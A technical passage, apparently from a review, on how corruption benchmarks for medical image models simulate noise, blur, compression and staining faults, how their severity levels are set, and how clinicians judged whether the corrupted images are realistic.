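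The value $c$ is a setting, not a measured number of photons. At the mildest level, yamle, a Python package with a copy of the ImageNet-C code, sets it to 60 for large images and 500 for images of 32 pixels or less. At 500, the spread of the bright pixel falls to 0.04.

Impulse noise replaces only a few pixels. With $p=0.03$, 97% of pixels keep their exact value, so the spread of 0.10 in the table is a poor guide to how much a typical pixel changes. The ImageNet-C code draws the noise separately for red, green and blue. Many networks expect three colour channels, so developers often store a grayscale scan as three identical copies. If they add the noise after copying, the scan gets coloured specks, which no X-ray detector produces.

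Rician noise is an MRI corruption. The scanner's signal has two components, each with Gaussian noise, and the image normally shows the magnitude of the combined signal, which can never be negative. Where the signal is 0.80, the result is almost the same as Gaussian noise. In the air around the head, which gives no signal, the average value rises from 0 to 0.10, so the background turns gray.

Rayleigh noise is the special case of Rician noise with no signal. Li and colleagues list both as corruptions for MRI, but Rayleigh noise describes the background, so it is unclear what it represents when software applies it to tissue. Noise from scanners that combine signals from several receiver coils can depart from the simple Rician formula.

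### Optics and movement: blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The operation is called convolution:

$$x'(i,j)=\sum_{u,v}k(u,v)\,x(i-u,\,j-v),\qquad \sum_{u,v}k(u,v)=1.$$

The kernel $k$ is a small grid of weights, and its shape determines the type of blur. Defocus blur uses a filled disk, because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disk. Gaussian blur uses a bell shape, and motion blur uses a line in the direction of movement.

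Suppose a single pixel of value 0.80, perhaps a tiny calcification, lies on a background of 0.20. Defocus blur with a radius of three pixels spreads the extra 0.60 over a disk of 29 pixels, raising each to only about 0.22. Motion blur with equal weights along a line of 15 pixels leaves a streak at 0.24. Defocus softens all edges equally, while motion blur smears edges that cross the direction of movement and preserves those that run along it.

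Zoom blur averages several copies of the image, each enlarged slightly more than the last. The centre stays fairly sharp while the edges smear outwards, so the blur is not a convolution with one fixed kernel.

Two programs can also compute the same type of blur differently. For example, yamle's modified copy of the ImageNet-C code computes motion blur without the external image library that the original needs. Scores from the two versions may therefore differ slightly, so researchers should report which code they used as well as the name of the corruption.

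### Processing and storage

Brightness, contrast and gamma corrections apply one curve to every pixel. In the contrast formula, $\mu$ is the mean value of the whole image.

| Operation | Formula | 0.20 becomes | 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, adding 0.10 | $x' = x+b$ | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Brightness, multiplying by 1.5 | $x' = kx$ | 0.30 | 1.00 (clipped from 1.20) |
| Contrast reduced to 0.4, $\mu=0.5$ | $x' = \mu+k(x-\mu)$ | 0.38 | 0.62 |
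| Gamma of 2 | $x' = x^{\gamma}$ | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Gamma of 0.5 | $x' = x^{\gamma}$ | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Benchmarks sometimes use the same name for different operations. Liu and colleagues define a brightness change as a uniform shift, while Di Salvo and colleagues' example settings, from 1.1 to 1.9, only make sense as multipliers. "Exposure" means gamma correction in Liu and colleagues' benchmark but multiplication in OmniCE, the pathology benchmark by Huang and colleagues.

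The contrast formula's effect on a pixel also depends on the rest of the image. If a wide black border lowers the mean to 0.20, the same setting leaves the dark pixel at 0.20 and moves the bright one to 0.44. The corruption then darkens the bright structure as well as reducing its contrast, so cropping the border beforehand would change the test.

All of these curves are reversible except where clipping or rounding has removed information. Multiplying by 1.5 turns every value above about 0.67 white, so the differences between those pixels are lost. Reducing contrast to 0.4 of its original value clips nothing but leaves about 100 of the 256 levels. Nearly all of the original detail remains, so a network that fails on such an image has mostly failed to adjust to the new scale.

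Pixelation, as Mu and Gilmer describe it, removes detail by shrinking the image and then enlarging it to its original size. At half size, averaging turns each block of two by two pixels into one value, so a fine stripe pattern that alternates between 0.20 and 0.80 becomes a uniform 0.50. Enlarging the image by repeating each pixel gives visible squares, while interpolating between pixels gives something closer to blur.

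JPEG compression is the most complicated of the common corruptions. The software first separates brightness from colour, and often stores the colour at lower resolution. It then divides each channel into blocks of eight by eight pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to finely chequered. The strength of the pattern with frequencies $u$ and $v$ is

$$F(u,v)=\tfrac14\,C(u)\,C(v)\sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7} f(i,j)\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{16},$$

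where $f$ is the pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale minus 128, $C(0)=1/\sqrt2$, and $C$ is 1 otherwise. This step, the discrete cosine transform, loses almost nothing. The loss comes from quantisation, in which the software divides each strength by a step size $Q(u,v)$ and rounds it to a whole number. The decoder multiplies it back:

$$F'(u,v)=Q(u,v)\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right).$$

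With a step of 20, a strength of 37 rounds to 40, but a strength of 9 rounds to 0 and the pattern disappears. The usual tables have larger steps for fine patterns, so faint texture disappears first. A lower quality setting enlarges all the steps. At very low quality, little more than the flat pattern survives, and the picture turns into visible squares.

### Tissue preparation: bubbles and stain

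A slide is a transparent object with light shining through it, so the natural unit is optical density, a measure of how much light the slide absorbs:

$$D=-\log_{10}x,$$

where $x$ is the fraction of light that gets through. Densities add when layers lie on top of each other. Huang and colleagues simulate a bubble by placing a ready-made template on the image and adding the densities,

$$D'=D_{\text{tissue}}+D_{\text{template}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x'=x_{\text{tissue}}\cdot x_{\text{template}}.$$

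If the dark rim of a bubble lets half the light through, a pixel of 0.80 becomes 0.40 and a pixel of 0.20 becomes 0.10. An ordinary photo editor would instead blend the image with a gray shape, and an equal blend with a gray of 0.40 gives 0.60 and 0.30. This lightens the dark pixel, but a rim that absorbs light can't brighten a cell nucleus beneath it. For folds, where two layers of tissue overlap, Huang and colleagues add densities, which is equivalent to multiplying the fractions of light let through. The bubble overlay leaves out refraction, which can distort the tissue under a real bubble.

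Liu and colleagues use simpler shapes. They draw bubbles as semi-transparent circles. A separate "dark spot" corruption covers part of the image and represents air bubbles, folded tissue and stain deposits together, so it can't show whether a model has particular trouble with folds.

Changing the strength of one dye takes more work, because every pixel mixes the blue of hematoxylin with the pink of eosin. Huang and colleagues separate them with a method that Macenko and colleagues published in 2009. It works as follows:

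1. Convert the red, green and blue values of each pixel to optical densities, and discard pixels that are almost clear.
2. Treat each remaining pixel as a point in a space with three axes, one per colour. If two dyes produce all the colour, the points lie close to a flat plane, which the software finds with a singular value decomposition.
3. Measure the direction of each point within the plane. The most extreme directions, apart from a few outliers, belong to pixels with nearly pure hematoxylin or nearly pure eosin. They give the colour vectors $v_H$ and $v_E$.
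4. For each pixel, find the amounts $c_H$ and $c_E$ for which $c_Hv_H+c_Ev_E$ best matches its density.

The software can then multiply the two dyes by separate factors $\alpha_H$ and $\alpha_E$ and convert the result back to an image:

$$x' = 10^{-(\alpha_H c_H v_H+\alpha_E c_E v_E)}.$$

Setting $\alpha_H=0.5$ and $\alpha_E=1$ halves the hematoxylin and leaves the eosin unchanged. To simulate uneven staining, such as that caused by residual wax, Huang and colleagues use different factors in randomly chosen areas.

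In a pixel with only one dye, multiplying the amount of stain by $\alpha$ changes $x$ to $x^{\alpha}$, which is the formula for gamma correction. Halving the stain turns 0.20 into 0.45 and 0.80 into 0.89, as in the table above. Separating the stains makes it possible to do this to the nuclei and the surrounding tissue independently.

The method works poorly when a patch contains very little of one dye, because no pixel then shows that dye's pure colour. Blood, brown pigment and pen ink also violate the assumption that all colour comes from two dyes. These problems are more likely in a patch of 96 by 96 pixels than in a whole slide, which is a reason to estimate the dye colours once per slide if the slide is available.

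### What an exported image has lost

The formulas use values from 0 to 1, but CT scanners measure in Hounsfield units, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. To export a slice as an ordinary picture, software maps a chosen range of these units, called a window, onto the scale from black to white. Gaussian noise of 0.08 is equivalent to 32 Hounsfield units in a 400-unit window, which is usual for the abdomen, and to 120 in a 1,500-unit window, which is usual for the lungs. A liver tumour may differ from healthy liver by only a few tens of units, so the same noise setting can produce quite different tests depending on the window.

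The window also changes where noise appears. In a window from −160 to 240, air is so far below the black end that real noise of 32 units would leave the air around the patient completely black. Adding noise to the exported image makes that air grainy and, for the same reason, puts dark specks in dense bone above 240. A network might react to this grain where a CT scan in that window would show none.

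Real CT noise is also correlated between neighbouring pixels, because reconstruction spreads random errors in the X-ray measurements across the slice, producing blotches and streaks. The benchmark formula instead draws an independent number for each pixel, and a network can remove much of this noise by averaging. Averaging over 25 pixels, for example, reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.08 to 0.016. Blotches the size of a small lesion do not average out in this way, so good results on Gaussian noise are weak evidence that a network will perform well on low-dose CT.

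The shot-noise formula is correct only if brighter pixels received more photons. A chest X-ray normally shows bone as white, although the fewest photons reach the detector behind bone. If the display simply inverts the counts, with a maximum of 60, a bone pixel of 0.80 received 12 photons and a lung pixel of 0.20 received 48. The correct spreads are then 0.058 for bone and 0.115 for lung, but the formula swaps these two values. Many systems instead take the logarithm of the counts before display, which makes noise strongest where photons are fewest. In that case the formula correctly gives bone more noise than lung, but only by coincidence and in the wrong proportions.

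Even in colour photographs of skin or the retina, pixel values are not proportional to light. Under the usual encoding for screens, a value of 0.20 represents about 3% of the maximum light and 0.80 represents about 60%. The ratio between these amounts of light is about 18, but the shot-noise formula uses a ratio of 4. Optical densities calculated directly from such pixel values are also approximate.

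Becker and colleagues point out that applying the same degradations in a different order generally gives a different image, and recommend that researchers always state the order. Di Salvo and colleagues corrupt images that are already 224 by 224 pixels, whereas in a clinic the fault occurs before resizing. If the original was 1,120 pixels wide, shrinking it by averaging combines 25 pixels into one and reduces independent noise by a factor of five. Noise of 0.08 in the small image therefore corresponds to 0.40 in the original, which would be an extremely bad image.

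The same applies to the other corruptions. A blur with a radius of three pixels in the small image corresponds to 15 pixels in the original, and each eight-pixel JPEG block covers 40 original pixels. The benchmark can thus produce compression blocks that are much larger relative to the anatomy than those in any file a hospital would keep. This matters a lot for translating a severity level into a scanner setting, but less for testing only how a network handles damaged input at 224 pixels.

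Many of the "clean" images have already been JPEG-compressed. The public dermoscopy and OCT collections behind MedMNIST, for example, distribute JPEG files. This compression removed some fine texture, so a mild JPEG corruption may have little left to remove. It also removed some of the finest grain from the camera's noise, whereas the benchmark adds its noise after compression, so that noise keeps its fine grain.

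### Simulating the cause

Some benchmarks try to imitate the process that produces the fault. OmniCE, by Huang and colleagues, uses a chemical, an optical and a mechanical "engine". The chemical engine uses the stain separation described above and also simulates sections of uneven thickness. This is physically reasonable because thicker tissue holds more dye and absorbs more light.

For defocus, the optical engine calculates a point spread function, the pattern into which the microscope spreads a single point of light. The calculation uses the wavelengths of red, green and blue light, the refractive index, and the numerical aperture of the microscope's objective (a measure of how wide a cone of light it collects). The engine then convolves each colour channel with its own pattern, which can vary across the image. The ordinary defocus corruption uses one disk for all colours and positions.

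The mechanical engine simulates single cracks and the fine parallel cracks called venetian. Huang and colleagues used ANSYS Workbench, an engineering simulation program, to model a thin section with irregular cracks. They set the material's stiffness, applied forces, and recorded how a mesh over the section deformed. The code then rotates the deformed mesh at random and moves each tile of the slide image to match. The tissue around a crack therefore stretches and shifts, which would not happen if the crack were simply drawn on the image as a black line.

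OmniCE does not model every fault in this much detail. For example, Huang and colleagues simulate knife lines with an overlay. They also apply every corruption to a finished scan, which already contains the effects of the scanner's own processing and compression.

For CT, the equivalent is to work with projections, the measurements that the scanner takes from many angles. A ray that passes through material with total attenuation $P$ reaches the detector with a photon count

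$$N\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(N_0e^{-P}),$$

where $N_0$ is the number of photons sent out. The scanner estimates the attenuation as $-\ln(N/N_0)$ and reconstructs the slice from all the rays. With $N_0=100{,}000$, a ray through about 15 cm of water ($P=3$) leaves roughly 5,000 photons and an error of 0.014. A ray through about 35 cm ($P=7$) leaves 91 photons and an error of 0.10. Low-dose noise is therefore worst along the longest paths through the body, such as from hip to hip, and produces streaks in that direction. No independent noise on the final pixels can reproduce this.

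Liu and colleagues make three of their CT degradations in this way. They add Poisson noise to the projections for low-dose scans, keep only some regularly spaced angles for sparse-view scans, and leave out part of the angular range for limited-angle scans. Simulating faults in MRI acquisition similarly requires a model of the raw signal.

Liu and colleagues took their images from existing question-and-answer collections, which contain finished images but no scanner measurements. The software therefore has to compute artificial projections from the image. If the display window had already cut off all values above 240, the software treats dense bone as much less dense than it was, and the streaks it causes will be too weak. The software also treats letters printed on the image as part of the patient. The method produces the right kind of pattern, including correlated noise, but the amount of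 corruption is only as accurate as the guess about the original measurements.

Simulating the cause of a corruption also takes more work. Gaussian noise takes one line of code, has one setting and runs on any image. OmniCE needs microscope and tissue properties, a library of templates and a mechanical simulation, and another group would have to copy all of these choices to get the same benchmark. Di Salvo and colleagues draw a random corruption for each image during training, which is practical only if the computation is fast. Mu and Gilmer warn that even their code for small handwritten digits is unsuitable for direct use in training.

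More exact models are probably worth building first for faults whose pattern depends on the whole scan, such as CT streaks, or on the structure of the tissue, such as cracks and uneven staining. A more exact model of defocus may change the image much less, since blurring with a simple disk already removes fine detail in roughly the right way. For CT, the most useful improvement would be to start from stored projections, or at least from slices in Hounsfield units, and to window and resize the image after applying the corruption.

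## How are the severity levels set?

The meaning of "JPEG compression, level 3" depends on the quality value that the benchmark's code assigns to it. Hendrycks and Dietterich use five levels because a corruption such as Gaussian noise can be harmless or destructive, depending on its strength. Their description of the benchmark's design gives no rule for choosing the settings. Designers of medical benchmarks have therefore worked out their own procedures, which differ a good deal.

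### Literature and judgement

Di Salvo and colleagues kept the five levels and chose the settings for each dataset after their literature review. In their example, the brightening factor might rise from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5. They give no numerical criterion for where a range should end, and they don't describe having clinicians check the settings. This procedure takes the least work, but nobody can tell from the level number whether a hospital would ever see such an image.

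Benchmark designers also choose how many levels to use. *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis* (2024), which tests a model that matches pathology images with text, uses four levels for each of seven corruptions.

### Tuning until a model fails

Mu and Gilmer used a more explicit rule for their corrupted handwritten digits. They gave each corruption an adjustable strength, then picked a strength at which networks made clearly more mistakes but a person could still read the digit. They checked readability by looking at the images. Each corruption has only one severity level.

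An ordinary network's error rate rose from 0.8% on clean digits to 8.8% on corrupted ones, and most of the digits it misclassified were easy for a person to read. Even after tuning, the corruptions were not equally hard. The network classified 98% of digits correctly under shot noise but only 56% when the digit was shifted to one side.

Tuning the severity levels against a model ensures that the test is hard enough to separate good models from bad ones. But it also means that the designers partly choose the error rate, since slightly stronger corruptions would have produced more errors. The 8.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often the network would fail in use. The settings also reflect the weaknesses of the particular networks the designers tried.

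The second half of Mu and Gilmer's rule is much harder to apply in medicine, because it takes a pathologist to check whether a blurred patch of lymph node still shows a metastasis, while anyone can check whether a handwritten 7 still looks like a 7.

### Asking pathologists and radiologists

Huang and colleagues consulted senior pathologists about the severity levels in OmniCE, their pathology benchmark. Each corruption has an adjustable parameter, such as the concentration of a stain or the area covered by fine parallel cracks. The pathologists confirmed that images in the chosen range could occur in practice. Once the most severe level was set, the researchers divided the range below it into even steps. They do not state how many pathologists took part or whether any disagreed.

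Fixing the worst case first is a good idea, because a specialist can more easily judge whether a slide is as bad as slides get than whether it deserves a 2 or a 3. The even division is less convincing, because equal changes in stain don't change brightness equally. If the pathologists accept half the normal amount of hematoxylin as the worst under-staining, the five levels multiply the stain by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A dark nucleus with a pixel value of 0.20 then brightens to 0.23, 0.28, 0.32, 0.38 and 0.45, so the last step is about twice as large as the first.

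Over-staining shows the opposite pattern. With factors from 1.2 to 2.0, the same nucleus darkens to 0.14, 0.11, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. The drop from the original image to level 1 is more than three times the drop from level 4 to level 5, and most of the visible change happens by level 2.

Huang and colleagues found that models lost more accuracy at higher severity levels and concluded that the levels accurately reflect image quality. The result supports the order of the levels but not their spacing, since almost any increasing series of settings would produce it.

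Liu and colleagues asked for judgements about diagnosis instead. For each type of degradation in MedQ-Deg, their question-and-answer benchmark, they showed three board-certified radiologists a continuous range of strengths. The radiologists marked two thresholds:

- L1, where the features needed for diagnosis remain intact.
- L2, where diagnosis is difficult but still feasible.

L0 is the clean image. This procedure comes closest to what a user of the benchmark wants to know, because it defines the levels by what a doctor can still do with the image. If a model fails at L1, the failure is hard to blame on image quality.

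Liu and colleagues do not explain how they combined the three radiologists' thresholds, and they give no parameter values, so another group could not reproduce the levels from the description. The benchmark also includes pathology slides, dermoscopy and endoscopy, which radiologists do not normally read. The severity definitions suit some degradations better than others. Rotating a scan removes almost nothing from it, so it is hard to see at what point diagnosis would become "difficult but feasible", yet rotation accounts for about 13% of the degraded items.

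The thresholds also apply to a type of degradation rather than to a particular image or question. A blur that leaves a large liver mass obvious may hide a small one, and a question about which organ is visible can be answered from a far more degraded image than a question about a subtle fracture. Liu and colleagues partly corrected for this by having the radiologists review the finished images and discard unsuitable ones.

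The spacing between levels also affects how to interpret the results here. Liu and colleagues report that most models lose little accuracy from L0 to L1 and much more from L1 to L2, which they call a "cliff effect". But if L2 is four times as strong as L1, a model whose accuracy falls steadily with corruption strength would show the same pattern. Readers can't distinguish a cliff from a steady decline without the parameter values.

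### Matching levels by a similarity index

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets severity levels with a formula instead of human judgement. The benchmark has 40 corruptions across eight modalities, including the metal streaks in CT that the older lists leave out. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window for brightness, contrast and pixel pattern, and gives identical images a score of 1.

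| Level | SSIM between clean and corrupted image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90–0.98 |
| 2 | 0.80–0.89 |
| 3 | 0.70–0.79 |
| 4 | 0.60–0.69 |
| 5 | 0.50–0.59 |

The software finds the setting for each level by binary search. It tries a strength in the middle of the possible range and computes the SSIM. If the corrupted image is too similar to the clean one, the search continues in the stronger half of the range, and otherwise in the weaker half, until the SSIM falls inside the band for that level. Some corruptions never reach the lowest band. A strong change in brightness, for instance, may leave the pattern of the pixels largely intact. Cui and colleagues therefore limit the number of attempts. A corruption that stops at level 4 is then easier on average than one that reaches level 5, although the method was supposed to remove such differences.

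The procedure is reproducible, needs no specialists, and gives every corruption the same nominal scale. But equal SSIM may not mean equal damage. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth from images, sought settings at which different corruptions appeared about equally strong. The chosen settings had an SSIM of 0.7 for blur, colour, weather and image-quality corruptions, but 0.2 for noise.

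To test this choice, they showed each participant a clean frame with three corrupted versions, at SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2. Participants picked the one that looked reasonably corrupted, meaning clearly degraded but still close to the original. On average, 87% of the answers matched the researchers' choice. If the same holds for medical images, noise at Cui and colleagues' level 5 looks considerably milder than blur at level 5. Nobody seems to have checked this on X-rays or slides, where grain and blur may hide different details.

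SSIM is also a poor guide to geometric changes, such as the rotation, scaling and shifting that Cui and colleagues include. It compares pixels at the same position, so a small shift can lower the score a lot even though the image has lost no detail. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) compares three indices on ImageNet-C images with added zooms and shifts. A multi-scale version of SSIM was more sensitive to zoom than the other two, while LPIPS, an index computed from the internal features of a neural network, was not sensitive enough to fog. Choosing a different index would therefore change which corruptions count as severe.

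### Level 3 of blur and level 3 of noise

The original recipe did not match the severity levels across corruptions. Becker and colleagues measured how strong each ImageNet-C level is on a set of everyday photographs. Two of their measures, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) and LPIPS, are easy to compare. More damage lowers PSNR and raises LPIPS. PSNR depends on the average squared difference between pixels, and a drop of 10 decibels (dB) means that this average is ten times larger.

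| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian blur, PSNR (dB) | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian noise, LPIPS | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian blur, LPIPS | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

At level 3, noise changes the pixels about five times as much as blur, measured by squared difference. By PSNR, even the strongest blur is milder than level 2 noise. By LPIPS, the strongest blur falls between level 3 and level 4 noise. So noise and blur at the same level aren't equally severe, and the size of the mismatch depends on the measure. If a model seems more sensitive to noise than to blur, the reason may only be that the designers chose stronger noise.

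The steps within one corruption are also uneven. For Gaussian blur, the drop is 3.3 dB from level 1 to level 2 but only 0.9 dB from level 3 to level 4. For saturation, level 3 is milder than level 2 by both measures, probably because the code removes colour at the low levels and adds it at the higher ones. Becker and colleagues also compared Gaussian blur in two programs that both use levels 1 to 5, and found that the levels did not match.

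Becker and colleagues stress that such measures describe the strength of a distortion and do not predict how hard a task becomes. Brightening is an example. If the steps in Di Salvo and colleagues' example range of 1.1 to 1.9 are even, two neighbouring structures with pixel values of 0.60 and 0.70 change as follows, with values clipped at 1:

| Level | Factor | First structure | Second structure | Difference |
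|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Levels 1 and 2 make the two structures slightly easier to tell apart. At level 4 the boundary disappears, so level 5 can't obscure it further. Although the parameter changes in five equal steps, the only step that matters diagnostically is the one from level 3 to level 4. For a darker pair at 0.20 and 0.30, the boundary never disappears, and by level 5 the difference has grown to 0.19. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes that in photographs, too, brightening an already bright image hides objects, while brightening a dark one can reveal them.

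Shen and colleagues drop fixed levels. They draw the corruption parameter at random from its whole range, measure how much visual information each corrupted image has lost on a scale from 0 to 1, and plot accuracy against that loss. The score is the area under the curve. A strong setting that does little damage to a particular image therefore counts as mild. By the same measure, ImageNet-C's five settings cover only a small part of the possible range for the corruptions they tested.

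They also ran the test on 7,718 people, recruited online, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. This gives a human curve to compare with the model's, so the benchmark designer doesn't have to decide in advance how much damage is too much. For medical images, the participants would have to be specialists, and no hospital department could supply the roughly 70,000 answers that Shen and colleagues collected on corrupted images. Testing doctors on a few hundred images at several corruption strengths would be feasible, and would show where they begin to fail.

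The measure that Shen and colleagues use cannot handle geometric changes. Like SSIM, it also treats all parts of the image alike, which is a basic weakness in medicine because the diagnosis may depend on a few pixels.

### Limits from clinical practice

Medicine already has scales for some corruptions. The Canadian Association of Radiologists and the European Society of Radiology have published guidance on lossy compression, such as JPEG. Both accept moderate compression, up to a compression ratio (original file size divided by compressed file size) that depends on the type of examination. A benchmark could place level 2 at the recommended limit and the higher levels beyond it. A model that failed at level 1 or 2 would then be failing on files that radiologists consider good enough for diagnosis.

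None of the benchmarks discussed here, including the one by Di Salvo and colleagues, connects its JPEG levels to a guideline. Cui and colleagues set theirs by SSIM, as they do for their other corruptions. Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues have no compression corruption.

The guidance gives limits as compression ratios, but JPEG software normally takes a quality setting, and at the same setting a smooth image shrinks much more than a grainy one. The code would have to search for the setting that gives the intended ratio for each image, much as Cui and colleagues search for an SSIM value. The limits also refer to full-size images, and a ratio that is harmless at that size could remove a lesion from a 224 by 224 pixel copy.

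Radiation dose would be a natural scale for CT noise. When random variation in the photon count causes most of the noise, a quarter of the dose gives about twice the noise. Levels 1, 2 and 3 could stand for a half, a quarter and an eighth of the usual dose, which a radiographer would understand. Liu and colleagues simulate low-dose scans, but they set the strength by the radiologists' thresholds rather than by a measured dose.

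Measured noise would serve the same purpose for other scanners. A team could record the noise in a few hundred routine examinations, then place level 1 at the median and level 5 near the worst scans that staff accepted. None of the four groups reports doing this. Faults such as folds or bubbles on a slide have no comparable physical scale, so pathologists' judgement is probably the best available basis for setting the levels.

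### How the range can decide the ranking

A benchmark's choice of severity range affects more than the size of the errors. Suppose a benchmark tests two models on only two corruptions, noise and blur. The figures below are invented error rates, each averaged over five levels.

| | Noise | Blur, strong range | Average | Blur, milder range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 40% | 30% | 28% | 24% |
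| Model B | 32% | 24% | 28% | 22% | 27% |

With the strong blur range, model B has the lower error, at 28% against model A's 30%. With the milder range, model A has the lower error, at 24% against 27%. The models and the noise are the same in both cases. Model A copes with mild blur but fails badly when the blur is strong, so removing the strongest settings cuts its error by 6 percentage points and model B's by only 1.

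Dividing by a reference model's errors, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do with AlexNet, does not reliably solve the problem. Model A's blur error fell by 30% and model B's by about 8%, so no single divisor can cancel both changes.

The right ranking depends on where the models will be used. If severely blurred images almost never reach the doctor because staff repeat the scan, model A is the better choice. In an emergency department that has to use whatever image it gets, model B may be better. An average over five levels gives the mildest and most severe images equal weight, although mild faults are presumably much more common. Shen and colleagues mention that a test can weight the levels to suit a particular use, such as by counting heavy snow more for a vehicle meant for the Arctic. A hospital could do the same if it knew how often each level of blur occurred.

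A developer can also gain an advantage, deliberately or not, by choosing the range after seeing the results. Publishing the settings and the error at each level makes this easier to detect. In the example, separate error figures for the five levels would show that model A's problem is with the most severe blur.

### When the disease is no longer visible

At the highest severity levels, it can become unfair to expect a model to predict the clean image's label. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to evaluate methods for steering a model's internal representation of images, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object.

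A medical benchmark can reach this point earlier, and at different levels for different diseases. One chest X-ray dataset in MedMNIST-C covers 14 findings, including lung nodules and enlarged hearts. A full-size X-ray detector is about 43 cm long, so each pixel in a 224 × 224 image covers nearly 2 mm, and a 6 mm nodule is about three pixels wide. A defocus blur with a radius of three pixels would reduce the nodule's contrast to roughly a quarter, and modest noise could hide what remained. The same blur would hardly affect the outline of the heart, which is dozens of pixels wide. Di Salvo and colleagues set the strength for the dataset as a whole, so a level that fairly tests detection of an enlarged heart can make a nodule impossible to detect.

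If the corruption has erased a nodule, the benchmark marks "no nodule" as an error, even though it is the correct reading of the corrupted image. Another model may predict "nodule" from some other clue, such as a marker that often appears on sick patients' films, and be marked right. At the highest levels, the score can therefore reward the wrong behaviour. In a clinic, the right response would be to reject the image, which a classifier with a fixed list of diseases cannot do.

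The procedures protect against this to different degrees:

| Benchmark | Condition for the strongest level | Is the label still fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Di Salvo and colleagues | The researchers' judgement after a literature review | Not checked separately |
| Mu and Gilmer | Networks fail, but a person can read the digit | Yes, by visual inspection |
| Huang and colleagues | Pathologists confirm that such a slide could occur | Not necessarily |
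| Liu and colleagues | Radiologists find diagnosis difficult but feasible | Mostly, though the threshold is not specific to each image |
| Cui and colleagues | SSIM of 0.50 to 0.59 | Unknown |

Realism and fairness are separate conditions. A laboratory can occasionally produce a slide so faded that no pathologist would make a diagnosis from it. Huang and colleagues' condition admits such a slide, but Liu and colleagues' condition excludes it.

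To keep corruptions realistic and images diagnosable, a benchmark designer could ask pathologists or radiologists to set the highest plausible corruption strength, then have other specialists diagnose a sample of images at each severity level without seeing the clean versions. If these specialists' accuracy on a disease falls sharply at some level, the benchmark should stop counting errors on that disease at that level, or at least report them separately.

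## Which corruptions do clinicians consider realistic?

Clinicians who reviewed corrupted images accepted more than nine out of ten of them. In the pathology benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, experts thought 127 of 135 corrupted lymph node images and 130 of 135 corrupted cervical cell images likely to occur in practice. For MedQ-Deg, Liu and colleagues had three radiologists check every degraded image together with its question, and the radiologists discarded about 8.3% of these pairs. Both figures are less informative than they look, because "realistic" can mean three different things:

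- The fault occurs in practice.
- The simulated version resembles the real fault.
- A clinician can still make the diagnosis from the image.

An image can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Noise does occur in CT, but adding independent noise to each pixel looks unrealistic because real CT noise forms blotches and streaks. A realistic air bubble can hide the only cancer cells in a pathology image. Snow never occurs in surgical images, but a surgeon could easily recognise an instrument through a light sprinkling of it.

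The designer should drop a corruption if the fault never occurs, fix the code if the simulation is poor, and lower the severity if clinicians can no longer make the diagnosis. The designer can't tell which of these to do from a single verdict of "realistic" or "unrealistic".

| | Reviewers | Does the fault occur? | Does the simulation resemble it? | Is the diagnosis still visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
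| Zhang and colleagues | Experts, number not given | Asked for each image | Not asked separately | Asked for each image |
| Huang and colleagues | Senior pathologists, number not given | Asked for the range of severity levels | Not asked separately | No question reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Three radiologists | A ground for discarding | Not asked separately | A ground for discarding |
| Di Salvo and colleagues | None reported | Literature review | Literature review | No check reported |

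### The pathology review

Zhang and colleagues took three images from each dataset and applied all nine corruptions at all five severity levels, which gave 45 versions of each image. Experts judged whether each version was likely to appear in the real world and whether they could still recognise what it showed.

| | Lymph node (PatchCamelyon) | Cervical cells (LocalTCT) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to occur | 127 of 135 (94%) | 130 of 135 (96%) |
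| Correctly recognised | 118 of 135 (87%) | 127 of 135 (94%) |

The plausibility result is fairly reassuring, even for the strong settings. The experts thought eight of the 135 lymph node images were unlikely, and 54 of the 135 were at levels 4 and 5. Even if all eight were at those two levels, the experts would still have accepted 46 of the 54.

But asking experts whether a corruption is plausible combines two questions, whether it occurs in practice and whether the simulated version resembles the real one. An expert may say yes because slides do get that blurred, without considering whether a real focusing error would blur them in the same way. The answers also don't show how often each corruption occurs.

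The recognition result is less conclusive. The experts failed on 17 lymph node images, but the total doesn't show how these were spread over the severity levels. If they were spread evenly, about one image in eight would be unrecognisable at each level. If all 17 were at level 5, the experts failed on 17 of the 27 images there, and most of that level would be an unfair test of a network.

The number of wrong answers also understates the number of unreadable images, because experts can guess correctly. PatchCamelyon has only two classes, tumour and no tumour, so an expert who can't see anything useful will still be right about half the time. Seventeen wrong answers therefore suggest about 34 unreadable images, a quarter of the total. The cervical images have six classes, so correct guesses are rarer, and eight wrong answers suggest about ten unreadable images.

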